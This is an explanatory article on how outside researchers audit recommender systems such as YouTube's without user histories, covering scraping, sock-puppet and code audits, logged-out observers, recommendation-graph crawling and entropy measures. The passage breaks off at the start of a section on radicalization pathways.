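# Auditing recommender systems without user histories: what logged-out and population-level recommendation graphs can and cannot show

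## How recommendations are made and how outsiders audit them

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person will see next from a collection too large to browse. Video feeds, shopping pages and news apps all use such systems. According to YouTube's blog, recommendations drive more viewing on the site than channel subscriptions or search. Companies publish only part of how their recommender systems work, so researchers, journalists and regulators also study them from outside by recording the recommendations.

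In a very simple study of this kind, a researcher starts a fresh browser without signing in to any account, opens a video about an election and writes down the twenty videos that YouTube lists beside it. The researcher then knows which videos appeared beside the starting video (the "seed"), in what order, on what date and from which country. If the researcher also opens each of the twenty videos and writes down its suggestions, the records form a recommendation graph, a network with arrows running from each video to the videos listed beside it.

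Someone who has watched political videos on YouTube for ten years might open the same seed video as the researcher and see a different set of twenty recommendations. The researcher cannot tell how many real viewers of the seed look at the list, what they click, or why each video was recommended. A video may be there because it covers the same election as the seed, because the same people tend to watch both, or because it is popular that week in that country. Even a "clean" browser may hold cookies or reveal its location, so the recommendations may still be partly personalized.

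### From a huge stock to twenty videos

Most commercial recommenders share a rough design, which *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray et al., 2022) describes, drawing partly on the experience of co-authors who build them. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the person and the moment. This step has to be fast, and it deliberately keeps more items than needed. Ranking scores each candidate and puts the highest first. Many systems add a re-ranking step that compares the candidates with one another, for instance to stop a single source from filling the list.

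YouTube's "watch next" list worked along these lines when *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) described its ranking system. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) quotes the engineers on the candidate stage, where several generators ran side by side. One matched the topics of the current video, another used how often people had watched a video together with the current one, and another used the viewer's own history. Together they retrieved a few hundred candidates for the ranking model to score.

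Ranking depends on predicted behaviour. For each candidate $i$ the model estimates the probability $p_k(i)$ that the viewer will react in way $k$ (click, share, keep watching), and the platform sets a weight $w_k$ for each reaction. In its basic form the score is

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(i)$$

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so outsiders can follow this step in some detail. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found that the main timeline starts from about 1,700 candidate posts and that the ranking model predicts 15 kinds of reaction to each. The code combines these predictions into a score, then adjusts it with multipliers. By default, it multiplies the score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the post's author, and by another 0.75 if the post is a reply, so a reply from someone the viewer does not follow keeps about 56% of its score.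 X can override these defaults on the live service. Engineers call ranking by such predictions "optimising for engagement". Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the normal use of a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else.

Four kinds of input feed these stages:

- the current item, such as the video now playing
- the behaviour of other people, including what viewers of that video also watched
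- the user's history, meaning what the platform has recorded of this person's earlier watching, searching, clicking and subscribing
- the circumstances: YouTube's fact sheet lists location, language and time of day, and YouTube's guide for video makers adds the device

Personalisation is the change in recommendations caused by a user's history or profile when the item and the circumstances are held fixed. The clean browser in the opening example removes the user's history and leaves the other three inputs in place.

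YouTube has since changed how it finds candidates. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large language model now retrieves videos for several main parts of the site. Engineers give each video a short code that condenses its content, and they train the codes so that videos people often watch together get similar ones. The model takes a viewer's watch history and current context and generates the codes of videos the viewer is likely to click next. The system then looks up those codes among billions of videos. An audit from 2019 or 2020 therefore examined a different system for finding candidates, even where the page looks much the same today.

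### Surfaces

Platforms recommend content in several places, called surfaces. On YouTube, Meßmer and Degeling list the homepage, search, autoplay (the video that starts when the current one ends), the list beside the video, and the Shorts feed of brief vertical clips. Each is a separate product with its own development team and objectives, so the phrase "the algorithm" is misleading.

The surfaces also rely on different inputs. YouTube tells its users that the current video is the main signal for what to suggest next, while the homepage relies primarily on watch history. If a user has switched watch history off and has no significant earlier history, the homepage shows a search bar and a menu instead of recommendations. So an auditor without a history may find little to collect on the homepage but a full list beside any video.

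For this reason, careful audits treat each surface separately. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of colonial content on YouTube, collected homepage suggestions, search results, autoplay videos and sidebar suggestions separately. It also held location and language constant by running the browsers on machines physically in Kyrgyzstan, with Kyrgyz as the preferred language. TikTok raises a different difficulty because its app opens on the "For You" feed, a stream that the platform chooses for each account. The feed has no list of recommendations tied to a particular video, as YouTube's sidebar does, so a graph of items and their neighbours represents it less naturally.

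### What an algorithm audit is

The term "audit" here comes from tests for discrimination rather than from accounting. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed field experiments to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later design, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as "Emily" and "Lakisha" and compare the replies. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed similar tests for internet platforms. They noted that a housing audit estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, whereas an algorithm audit usually examines one platform. They also argued that a single trial, which by their standard would include the list of twenty videos, proves little because any one recommendation can have many causes.

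*Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) defines an algorithm audit as repeatedly and systematically giving an algorithm inputs and observing its outputs to infer how it works inside. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an audit as a systematic assessment of an algorithm's negative impacts on people's rights and interests. A properly collected recommendation graph can meet the first definition, but to meet the second, its makers must also argue that the pattern in it harms somebody.

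Auditors work in four main ways. In a **scraping audit**, a program collects what a platform's pages show to a visitor, as in the opening example. Some auditors instead query an official data interface, or API. Meßmer and Degeling point out that scraping misses personalisation for specific accounts, and that API data can differ from what real users see.

In a **sock-puppet audit**, automated accounts or browsers imitate users, and auditors call a puppet "trained" if they have first given it a history. Solarova and colleagues ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days, each pair consisting of a supposed minor and a supposed adult with the same interests, and collected 7,095 videos. In some newer studies, such as *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a language model plays the user. The old weakness remains, which *Tackling the Algorithmic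 Control Crisis* (2025) puts bluntly: without a benchmark against real people, nobody can say whether an effect extends beyond the artificial accounts. (The border with scraping is thin. A blank new account counts as an untrained sock puppet.)

A **crowdsourced** or **data-donation audit** uses records donated by real users. The German organisation AlgorithmWatch's DataSkop project collected YouTube recommendations this way around the 2021 federal election. It recruited volunteers through public channels, and Meßmer and Degeling report that the sample was skewed towards users who are easy to reach. Donated records can also be incomplete because some posts disappear before researchers collect them, according to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026).

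A **code audit** examines the program itself. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one inspected source code, and that one did not concern a recommender system. They audited roughly 615,000 lines of code released by X. The release includes the scoring formula, but they found 13 points where code that actually runs depends on something X did not publish, including the ranking models and the live values of all 30 ranking weights.

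### Why auditors often lack user histories

Platforms hold users' histories, and large technology companies are generally reluctant to share data (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024, *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*). X withdrew its free research API for academics in 2023, and Meta shut CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In September 2026, a British expert taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

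Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, approved researchers can request non-public data from the largest services to study risks to society. According to *Puppets or partners?* (2026), the detailed procedure dates only from July 2025 and the request portal from October 2025. The paper also reports that platforms have delayed or refused requests even for public data, and that researchers have to specify exactly what they need, which is hard for anyone who has not seen what the platform keeps. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

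Privacy law limits data sharing even when everyone involved is willing. A watch history can reveal a person's politics, health or religion, and the EU's data protection rules allow researchers to collect only what their purpose strictly requires, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains. People who donate their data also often cannot supply the whole record. Meßmer and Degeling give the example of the complete watch history of a many-year-old account.

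An auditor can also create artificial viewing histories. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) had each sock puppet log in and watch 40 videos for up to 30 minutes each, or as much as 20 hours per puppet, before the main test began. Each of these puppets needs an account, and a platform may require a phone number to open one. Most platforms forbid sock puppets in their terms of service, and some may detect them and serve them different recommendations. Scraping often breaks the terms of service too, but it needs no accounts, volunteers or invented histories, which largely explains why so many audits have relied on it.

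### Filter bubbles and rabbit holes

Two worries about recommender systems drove much of this research, and people often run them together.

The first is the filter bubble, a term from the title of Eli Pariser's 2011 book. The claim is that a platform learns what a person likes or believes and then shows that person more and more of it. Pappalardo and colleagues, who sorted 144 articles by the effects they measured, define a filter bubble as content conforming to the user's own preferences or beliefs. An echo chamber, according to Meßmer and Degeling, arises instead from people's own tendency to seek like-minded company, so a test for filter bubbles has to separate the system's choices from the user's. Stray and colleagues call the term somewhat vague, and Liu and colleagues avoid it because, in audits up to 2024, a topic that a puppet had watched heavily rarely filled more than half of the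 puppet's recommendations.

A rabbit hole is a path that someone follows from an ordinary video to steadily more extreme or narrower material by repeatedly accepting the next recommendation. Liu and colleagues call this "radicalisation" when the recommended content becomes progressively more extreme. Meßmer and Degeling use "rabbit hole" more broadly, for any excessive exposure to one kind of content, including on a feed that adapts to the account.

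Only the filter bubble depends on a user's history by definition, because it reflects preferences the platform has inferred from its record of that user. A rabbit hole may deepen as a history builds up, but it could also form without one if the links between videos lead every visitor the same way. Suppose two people with opposite politics open the same election video and see the same twenty suggestions. Even if the list is one-sided, it is not evidence of a filter bubble, because it has not adapted to either person. It could still be the first step into a rabbit hole for both, but someone would have to follow the suggestions further to find out.

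## What "logged out" and "population-level" mean

"Logged-out", "non-personalised" and "population-level" mean different things, though researchers often use them interchangeably to describe recommendation lists collected without user histories. A logged-out browser can still carry months of viewing history, and a non-personalised list can look very different from what a video's real viewers see on average.

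Some notation helps to keep these apart. Let

$$L(v, h, c)$$

be the list that a platform shows beside item $v$ to a viewer with history $h$ in circumstances $c$. The circumstances are the place, language, device and time, plus any live experiment that the platform is running on that visit. Other facts that follow a person from one visit to the next, such as a stated age or a record of visits to other websites, go into $h$ as well. If the platform has nothing of this kind, $h = \text{none}$. On the homepage, where no video is playing, $v$ just stands for the homepage.

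Personalisation is then the difference between $L(v, h, c)$ and $L(v, \text{none}, c)$ for the same $v$ and $c$. Auditors without user histories usually want to record $L(v, \text{none}, c)$. Whether they can depends on what the platform can detect about their browser, account or program.

### What the platform knows about each observer

The simplest observer is a program that requests a page without sending cookies and keeps none of the identifiers that come back. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, collected suggestions this way every day from October 2018 to February 2020, using requests that carried no identifying cookie. Google can still collect other data from such a request. Its *Privacy Policy* lists the IP address, the type and settings of the browser and device, the operating system and the time of the request,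 and an IP address indicates a location. Faddoul and colleagues used American addresses, so their lists reflect a country but no user's history.

The effect of a browser's location is hard to predict. In *Empire Amplifier*, 232 fresh browsers opened the YouTube homepage in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, and another 232 in Kochkor, a village in a region with almost no native Russian speakers. The shares of Russian-language and Kyrgyz-language videos did not differ significantly between the two places. The difference might well have been larger between two countries.

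Live experiments are harder to hold fixed. According to RustyPipe's *A/B-Tests*, developers' notes for an unofficial YouTube client, YouTube chooses at random which new features to switch on when a visitor starts a session, and a cookie ties the visitor to that choice. An auditor who discards cookies after every request therefore gets a new draw each time. Keeping the cookie fixes the draw but lets a history build up. (The notes list features that the developers ran into while maintaining their software, so they don't reveal how often YouTube experiments with the ranking itself.)

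A logged-out browser that keeps its cookies can still build up a viewing history. Google stores what it collects from signed-out visitors under identifiers tied to the browser, app or device. In 2021 Google said that one cookie, VISITOR_INFO1_LIVE, enabled personalised YouTube recommendations based on past views and searches, and expired six months after its last use. YouTube's help page *View, delete or turn watch history on or off* explains how signed-out visitors can pause or clear their watch history. Auditors use such histories to create test viewers. The "Kyrgyz child" and "Russian adult" viewers in *Empire Amplifier* were browsers with no Google account, each of which had been used to watch ten suitable videos.

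A browser can also start without a history and acquire one during the audit. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, ran more than 12,000 sessions on YouTube during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Each session began in a new browser without cookies, which opened a random video from the French "National News" section, played it for about five minutes and then let autoplay choose four more. The history was empty at the first video and held four videos by the fifth. Figeac and colleagues treat the first step as the system's baseline and the later ones as a test of how viewing within a session affects later recommendations. A graph that pooled all five steps would mix recommendation lists made with and without a history.

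Some of the history may come from outside YouTube, because many news sites carry Google's tracking code. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, sent logged-out sock puppets to news articles and compared their YouTube homepages before and after. Their first results, from 100 puppets, concern articles that fact-checkers had marked as misinformation. In Chrome with its default settings, the wording of the suggested videos became more similar to known false claims, by 0.0134 on a scale from −1 to 1. This did not happen in Brave, a browser that blocks such tracking. The shift is tiny, and Chouaki and colleagues call the results preliminary and give no margin of error. Even so, a careful auditor would use a browser that has not visited other sites first.

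A new account has no watch history either, but it is not anonymous. Google has a name for its owner and perhaps a phone number, and according to YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results*, activity elsewhere in a Google account may influence recommendations. An account opened only for an audit has no such activity at first, so it is probably close to $h = \text{none}$ until it plays its first video. The age given in the account settings may not matter much, since earlier audits cited in *Empire Amplifier* found no statistically significant effect.

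On an older account, deleting videos from the watch history stops YouTube from basing recommendations on them, while pausing the history only keeps new videos out of it. YouTube also uses likes, channel subscriptions and clicks on "Not interested", and users have to remove "Not interested" feedback separately. An account whose watch history is off and empty may therefore still have a good deal in $h$. The YouTube app also has an Incognito mode, in which, according to YouTube, the user stays signed in but the app behaves as if they were signed out.

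In the undated blog post *the paradox of YouTube recommendations*, Greenhalgh reports having watch history switched off on two Google accounts. In a browser signed in to Google, the suggestions beside a video are generic and obviously connected to that video. On a phone whose browser is not signed in, they are far more personal and follow what Greenhalgh has watched on that phone. Here the signed-in account is closer to $h = \text{none}$ than the signed-out phone. This is one person's experience, and the devices differ too, but the result is what one would expect if the phone's browser keeps its cookies. Greenhalgh complains that people must register with Google to ask it not to use their viewing. According to its help page, YouTube now offers the pause setting to signed-out visitors, but they presumably have to set it again on every device because the identifier belongs to one browser.

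Finally, auditors could once query YouTube's API for the videos related to a given one instead of collecting them from the page. The R function *get_related_videos*, which sent this query, took a video's identifier, a number of results and a safe-search setting, none of which describes a viewer. But the function requested 50 videos by default, whereas auditors typically collected about 20 from the page, so it is safer to treat the API's results as a separate list than as $L(v, \text{none}, c)$.

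### The feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act adds an observer who may have used a platform for years but has asked it not to use that record. Article 38 obliges very large platforms, YouTube among them, to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) explains the requirement this way: neither the content that a user sees nor its order may result from automated analysis of that user's personal data, such as online behaviour. (EDRi is a digital rights organisation based in Brussels.)

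The rule concerns the user's own data, so a feed without profiling can apparently still rely heavily on what other users watch. EDRi suggests, for example, that YouTube could fill the homepage with the videos other users watched most in the past hour, day or week.

In February 2026 EDRi tested how YouTube provides the Article 38 option on the web and in its Android app. The only way to reach it was to switch off YouTube History, which took at least five steps on the web and seven in the app, and YouTube did not mention on any screen along the way that an alternative recommender existed. Switching back took two clicks. With history off, the homepage was blank, but recommendations still appeared beside a playing video. EDRi writes that these are "presumably" not based on profiling, but it examined only the settings and screens and did not test whether likes or subscriptions still changed the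 recommendations. For an auditor, YouTube's Article 38 option is therefore an account with its history switched off, and the same doubts apply about what remains in $h$.

EDRi's complaint to the Belgian regulator, filed in March 2026, argues among other things that a blank homepage breaks Article 38 because the homepage is one of YouTube's recommender systems and has no alternative without profiling. This is EDRi's argument, not a ruling, although an Amsterdam court had already found against Meta over how Facebook and Instagram present the choice of feed. The EU's data protection board (EDPB, 2025) advises platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge users towards profiling. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found significant inconsistencies in the methods of the official auditors, so their audits have not settled how well the platforms comply.

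### Three things called "population-level"

People use "population-level" for at least three different things, and a recommendation graph may contain only some of them.

One is the blank list, $L(v, \text{none}, c)$, which a logged-out observer records if everything goes well. It is "population-level" in the weak sense that it belongs to no particular person.

Another is the population average. Suppose $n$ real people open video $v$, each with their own history $h_i$ and circumstances $c_i$, and let $x$ be the share of a list that has some property, such as extreme content. The average is

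$$\bar{x}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x\big(L(v, h_i, c_i)\big)$$

To calculate this, an auditor needs the lists that real viewers received, or a good sample of them. The auditor also has to decide whether a person who opens the video ten times counts once or ten times.

The third consists of links between items that the platform computes from everyone's behaviour, such as how often people watch both $v$ and $w$. These links are inputs to the recommendation lists rather than lists themselves, and they can affect a blank observer's list as well as anyone else's. Figeac and colleagues describe their first step as independent of user preferences, which must mean the preferences of the user in that session. The step may still reflect the past viewing of millions of other people.

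The blank list and the population average are the easiest to confuse, and they can be far apart. Here is an example with invented numbers. A video has 1,000 viewers, and each sees 20 recommendations. For 900 of them, 0.1% of the slots hold extreme items. The other 100 have watched a lot of extreme material before, and for them the figure is 20%. The average is

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.09\%$$

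A blank observer may well get a list like the majority's and measure 0.1% extreme items, about a twentieth of the true average. Of the 20,000 slots, 418 hold extreme items, and 400 of those are shown to just 100 people. The observer would miss nearly all of them, even with a perfectly clean browser. Thousands of repeated requests would reduce the random error in the 0.1% estimate but would not correct the gap between it and the true average.

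The error can also run the other way. Suppose instead (again with invented numbers) that the default list beside a video is 5% extreme. For 900 of the 1,000 viewers, a long history of cookery and football pushes most of this out and leaves 0.5%. The remaining 100 have little history and see the default. Now the average is

$$0.9 \times 0.5\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.95\%$$

and the blank observer, who reads 5%, overstates it more than five times. So it would be wrong to treat a logged-out figure as a cautious minimum. Without information about real viewers, an auditor doesn't know which way the error runs.

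Even a fairly strong assumption leaves a wide range of possible averages across viewers. Suppose 0.1% of the items recommended to the blank observer are extreme, and the auditor knows that 90% of viewers see exactly that share but knows nothing about the other 10%. The average could be anywhere from 0.09%, if the other viewers see no extreme items, to 10.09%, if they see only extreme items.

Faddoul and colleagues estimated the share of YouTube's suggestions that promoted conspiracy theories, then made a second estimate that weighted each starting video by its views. At the peak, around the end of 2018, the unweighted estimate was almost 10% and the weighted one about 6%. The weighting accounts for how often each video is watched but not for differences between viewers, since all the suggestions were collected without a watch history. Faddoul and colleagues acknowledged that people who had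 already watched conspiracy videos would see a higher proportion of them.

### How access changed between 2019 and 2026

Faddoul and colleagues explain that, at the time of their study, YouTube computed "recommended for you" videos from the user's viewing history, while videos marked "recommended" were not individualised. They reasoned that their cookie-free requests could return only "recommended" videos. These could still depend on what other people had watched, because the labels concerned only the viewer's own history.

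Some suggestions combined the behaviour of a population with an individual history. YouTube's *Giving you more control over your Homepage and Up Next videos* (2019) announced small explanatory boxes for suggested videos from channels the viewer hadn't seen before. YouTube had picked these videos because people with similar interests had liked and watched them, and finding those people requires knowing something about the viewer.

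Two changes within two days in August 2023 made audits without histories harder. The first was the end of the related-videos query. Google announced on 12 June 2023 that it would retire the query, and its record of changes to the interface confirms that support ended on 7 August. The R function now returns an error, and its documentation suggests a keyword search instead, which is no real substitute because search is a different surface. Auditors who want to know what YouTube recommends beside a video now have to load the video's page. (The API also lost its general chart of popular videos in July 2025, when YouTube limited the chart to trending music, films and games. An auditor might have used it to check whether a blank list was simply a list of hits.)

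The other change came on 8 August, when YouTube began removing suggested videos from the homepages of people who had watch history turned off and no significant earlier history, according to the announcement quoted in Pixel Envy's *YouTube No Longer Suggests Videos on the Homepage*.

Reports conflict on whether this covered logged-out visitors from the start. Neowin's *YouTube will remove recommended videos for users with turned-off watch history* found at the time that it did not seem to affect them, but 9to5Google later wrote that YouTube had stopped recommending videos to them in August as well. The suggestions came back at the end of November. 9to5Google saw generic recommendations on the logged-out homepage, and some users took this as a change of policy, but YouTube said on 1 December that it had found and resolved an error and was continuing with the new design (PiunikaWeb, 2023).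 By March 2024, people who were logged out or in a private window saw only an invitation to start watching, according to a BleepingComputer report picked up in Slashdot's *YouTube Stops Recommending Videos When Signed Out of Google*.

In 2026, a logged-out visitor with a fresh browser still finds no recommendations on YouTube's homepage. Chouaki and colleagues observed that none appeared until the browser had played at least one video, and YouTube's help page gives the same rule for new users. An undated article on Chipp.in reports that the page stayed empty even after searches and plays. The 2026 audit is better evidence for the present because its puppets collected homepage recommendations after a single video, but YouTube may not treat every visitor alike.

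The evidence for the list beside a video is less direct. EDRi still found recommendations there in February 2026, but for a signed-in user with history off. YouTube does not require a history to show this list, so a logged-out visitor almost certainly gets one too. History also seems to affect this list less than the homepage. In data from 2022, Liu and colleagues found that watching many videos on one topic changed the homepage much more.

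As a result, auditors can no longer count on repeating some of the older homepage experiments. *Empire Amplifier* recorded the top six homepage recommendations for browsers that had watched nothing, but the browsers that Chouaki and colleagues used would have shown no recommendations at that point. Their puppets first had to watch a sports video, so even the "baseline" homepage in their audit comes after one video, and a different first video might have given a different baseline. Auditors can still collect the recommendations shown beside a video with no history behind them, as long as they use a new browser each time.

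## How a recommendation graph is built and what is measured on it

To build a recommendation graph, an auditor has to decide where to start, how often to request each list, which suggestions to keep and when to stop. Different decisions produce different graphs, even on the same platform on the same day.

Roth, Mazières and Menezes (2020), in *Tubes and bubbles topological confinement of YouTube recommendations*, examined whether YouTube's recommendations confine people to a small range of videos. In 2019 they built a graph around each of 684 seed videos. They set personalised suggestions aside and studied what they called the "mean field", the suggestions attached to a video whoever is watching. The name can mislead, because a mean-field model in physics replaces many individual influences with a single average one. Roth and colleagues collected blank lists, $L(v, \text{none}, c)$, and did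 not average the lists that real viewers saw. They thought YouTube most likely derived these suggestions from the past behaviour of many users, but they did not try to work out how.

Auditors could use YouTube's "Recommended for you" label to check for personalization in a list that was supposed to have none. In October 2020, the label began to disappear from the pages of 185 volunteers who donated browser data, according to Tracking Exposed's *Google small steps against transparency while claiming the opposite*.

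### Choosing the seeds

Roth and colleagues took their seeds from five sources:

- 178 videos linked from the top posts of popular Reddit forums (median 1.6 million views)
- 161 of the most viewed videos from YouTube's most-subscribed channels, which they found through Wikipedia (median 91 million)
- 184 videos that Twitter users shared most under hashtags about the 2019 European Parliament election (median 10,000)
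- 73 of the most viewed videos from German political parties (median 111,000)
- 88 of the most viewed videos from French political parties (median 33,000)

About half of the seeds therefore came from election-related sources, so an average over all 684 does not describe YouTube as a whole. A random set of seeds would instead consist mostly of videos that hardly anyone watches. Roth and colleagues drew 50 videos at random as a check and found a median of 115 views.

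### Why one request is not enough

Roth and colleagues collected the lists by sending requests from about a hundred IP addresses in the Paris region, in anonymous sessions that kept nothing between requests. Each request returned 19 or 20 suggestions, but the suggestions for the same video changed considerably between requests. To measure this variation before building any graphs, they requested the list for every seed 2,000 times, about once every ten minutes for almost two weeks.

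They ranked each seed's suggestions by frequency and found what they call a plateau, a group of videos that appeared in most requests, several of them nearly every time. Below that group, the frequencies dropped steeply. They located the drop with a change-point analysis, a statistical method for finding where a series shifts. The plateau held 23.6 videos on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. A list has at most 20 places, so a single request cannot contain a typical plateau.

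Errors add up as the crawl moves outward. Over 200 requests, the tenth most frequent suggestion appeared about 70% of the time. If each of the three links in a path appears in 70% of requests, independently of the others, a crawl that requests each list once will record the whole path with probability $0.7^3$, or about 34%. It will also pick up some suggestions that appear once in a hundred requests and draw the same arrow for them as for suggestions that always appear. Two such crawls on the same afternoon could give noticeably different graphs, and an auditor might mistake the difference for a change in YouTube's system. Roth and colleagues found that 20 requests per video were enough to identify the plateau, and they kept only the suggestions in it.

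### Crawling outward

Roth and colleagues collected the plateau of a seed video, then the plateau of each video in it, then the plateaus of the videos those led to. On average this gave 23.6 videos at depth one, 325 at depth two and 2,830 at depth three. They did not collect the lists of the videos at depth three. The average graph had 3,179 videos and 7,263 links and took about 58 hours to collect, so this "snapshot" covers more than two days.

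If no two lists had shared a video, 23.6 suggestions per video would have led to roughly 560 videos at depth two and 13,000 at depth three. The real numbers are much smaller because the lists overlap heavily. Every list that Roth and colleagues collected had around 20 suggestions, but the graphs average only about 2.3 links per video because nearly nine in ten videos are at depth three and have no outgoing links in the data.

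In *MythTriage*, Jung, Mittal and colleagues (2025) studied myths about opioid addiction, such as the idea that treatment with medication merely swaps one drug for another. They started from 1,776 videos that YouTube's search returned for opioid-related queries. In December 2024, they followed the top four suggestions of every video through five levels, without personalisation. The resulting graph had 164,085 videos and 342,707 links. Keeping four suggestions instead of about 24 let them go deeper, but their graph leaves out everything further down the list.

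Some crawls follow a single chain of recommendations from each seed instead of branching. In *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025), a browser with no login, cookies or history opened each of 1,000 seed Shorts and scrolled through the next ten. The tenth Short comes after nine others in the same session, so that recommendation is not strictly free of viewing history. The autoplay sessions of Figeac and colleagues are also chains, although the researchers recorded about 1.31 million suggestions alongside the videos that played.

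### Size, entropy and transition tables

The simplest measure is $N$, the number of videos in the graph. It includes every video within three clicks of the seed, whether or not a person is likely to reach it.

Random-walk entropy also takes the arrangement of the links into account. A simulated walker starts at the seed and keeps picking one of the available suggestions at random. If $f_i$ is the share of the walk's visits that go to video $i$, the entropy of the walk is

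$$\eta = -\sum_i f_i \log_2 f_i$$

This measure is zero if the walker never leaves one video and highest if every visit is to a different video. Roth and colleagues ran 100,000 walks of up to 20 steps on each graph and took the average.

A small example shows the calculation. Take four videos, A to D, with A as the seed. A links to B and C, B links back to A, C links to D, and D links to B. A walk of three steps makes four visits, counting the start, and there are only three possible walks:

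| Walk | Probability | Shares of visits | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B | 1/4 | A 1/2, B 1/2 | 1 |
| A, B, A, C | 1/4 | A 1/2, B 1/4, C 1/4 | 1.5 |
| A, C, D, B | 1/2 | 1/4 each | 2 |

The average is $\frac{1}{4}(1) + \frac{1}{4}(1.5) + \frac{1}{2}(2) = 1.625$ bits, and $N$ is 4. If A and B linked only to each other, $N$ would be 2 and every walk would have an entropy of 1 bit. Size and entropy probably rise and fall together in real graphs too.

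A transition table groups videos by category. Each entry gives the share of links from one category that lead to a given category, so every row adds up to 100%. A high share of links within a category does not necessarily indicate confinement, because if 60% of all videos were music, a random list would also be 60% music on average. To account for this, Kaiser and Rauchfleisch, in Brookings' *How YouTube helps form homogeneous online communities*, compared their graphs of German and American channels with random networks and found that YouTube's recommendations stayed inside communities more.

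The overall share of a category and its transition rate can move in opposite directions. In the graph that Jung and colleagues built, videos supporting opioid myths made up 4.9% of recommendations at the first level and 0.3% at the fifth. But the share of recommendations from myth-supporting videos that led to other myth-supporting videos rose from 12.7% to 22.2%. The outer levels consist mostly of unrelated videos, while the few myth-supporting ones left there link to one another more often. A walker who picks at random would meet fewer myths with each step, and one who picks a myth-supporting video whenever possible would keep finding more. (Language models labelled the videos, and at a share of 0.3% even a low rate of false alarms could distort the figures.)

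### What the 684 graphs looked like

Roth and colleagues found that graphs with fewer videos tended to have higher entropy, meaning that walks through them were more varied (correlation −0.71). Seeds with more views tended to have smaller graphs (−0.44) and higher entropy (0.36). The age of the seed made almost no difference to graph size or entropy.

Roth and colleagues explain the more varied walks in smaller graphs by how densely the videos are linked. In a small graph, many links lead to videos that also appear in other lists, so a walker can get from almost any video to almost any other. A large graph has more videos, but they lie along separate branches, and a walker who has gone down one branch can't easily reach the others.

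They also repeated the calculation with YouTube's topic categories in place of individual videos. Category entropy rose with graph size (0.45). Walks in compact graphs therefore passed through more videos but fewer kinds of video, and in that sense the space was narrower. In a small test, six people rated how similar the videos in a seed's plateau were to one another, and they rated the videos most alike in plateaus from the high-entropy, compact end.

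Part of the −0.71 correlation between entropy and graph size $N$ may come from where the crawl stopped. Roth and colleagues do not explain what a 20-step walk does when it reaches a video at depth three, whose recommendations they never collected. If the walk ends there, one that heads straight outward visits four videos and scores 2 bits, whether the outer layer holds a thousand videos or five thousand. In a compact graph, more links lead back towards the seed, so the walk lasts longer. If it visits eight different videos once each, it scores 3 bits. Those links also keep $N$ low because they add no new videos. Entropy and size would then move in opposite directions largely because of the cut-off, and a deeper crawl might give a weaker correlation.

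The finding about categories is harder to attribute to walk length. Longer walks have more chances to reach a new category, yet the longer walks in compact graphs reached fewer. The evidence that compact graphs cover fewer topics is therefore stronger than the evidence that they offer more varied paths.

Roth and colleagues suggest that popularity causes the narrowing, because each view gives YouTube more evidence about what belongs with a video and so makes its suggestions more focused. In a preprint, *Tubes & Bubbles* (2020), they wrote that graphs contract as videos receive views. The journal version reports only that videos with more views have more compact graphs. They compared different videos at one time rather than following the same videos as their audiences grew, and popular videos differ from obscure ones in many other ways. Music, for example, was by far the largest category among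 the seeds from the most-subscribed channels.

The transition tables suggest that recommendations are somewhat confined by topic. Music videos linked overwhelmingly to other music videos, and news and politics videos also tended to link to more of the same, whereas "People & Blogs" videos often linked to other categories, especially entertainment. Suggested videos usually had about as many views as the current one. Roth and colleagues found no such pattern for controversial videos, which they identified by the ratio of likes to dislikes. These tended to link to videos that viewers liked better.

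The graphs also changed quickly. After two weeks of repeated requests, an average of 58% of the videos in a seed's plateau were new to it, but almost four in five of these had been in the original graph, two or three steps from the seed. Together, these averages imply that only about an eighth of the later plateau came from outside the original graph. A claim that YouTube recommends one particular video beside another may therefore be out of date within two weeks, while a description of the surrounding neighbourhood stays accurate for longer.

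### Walks between political communities

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, used a graph to study whether recommendations lead towards extreme content. They chose 349 channels in advance and sorted them into groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web", or I.D.W. (85 channels), consists of academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ. The "Alt-lite" (112) flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies embracing them, and the "Alt-right" (84) openly promotes them. The other 68 were popular media channels, included for comparison. The boundaries between groups are blurry, and the two people who labelled most of the channels initially agreed on about 76% of them.

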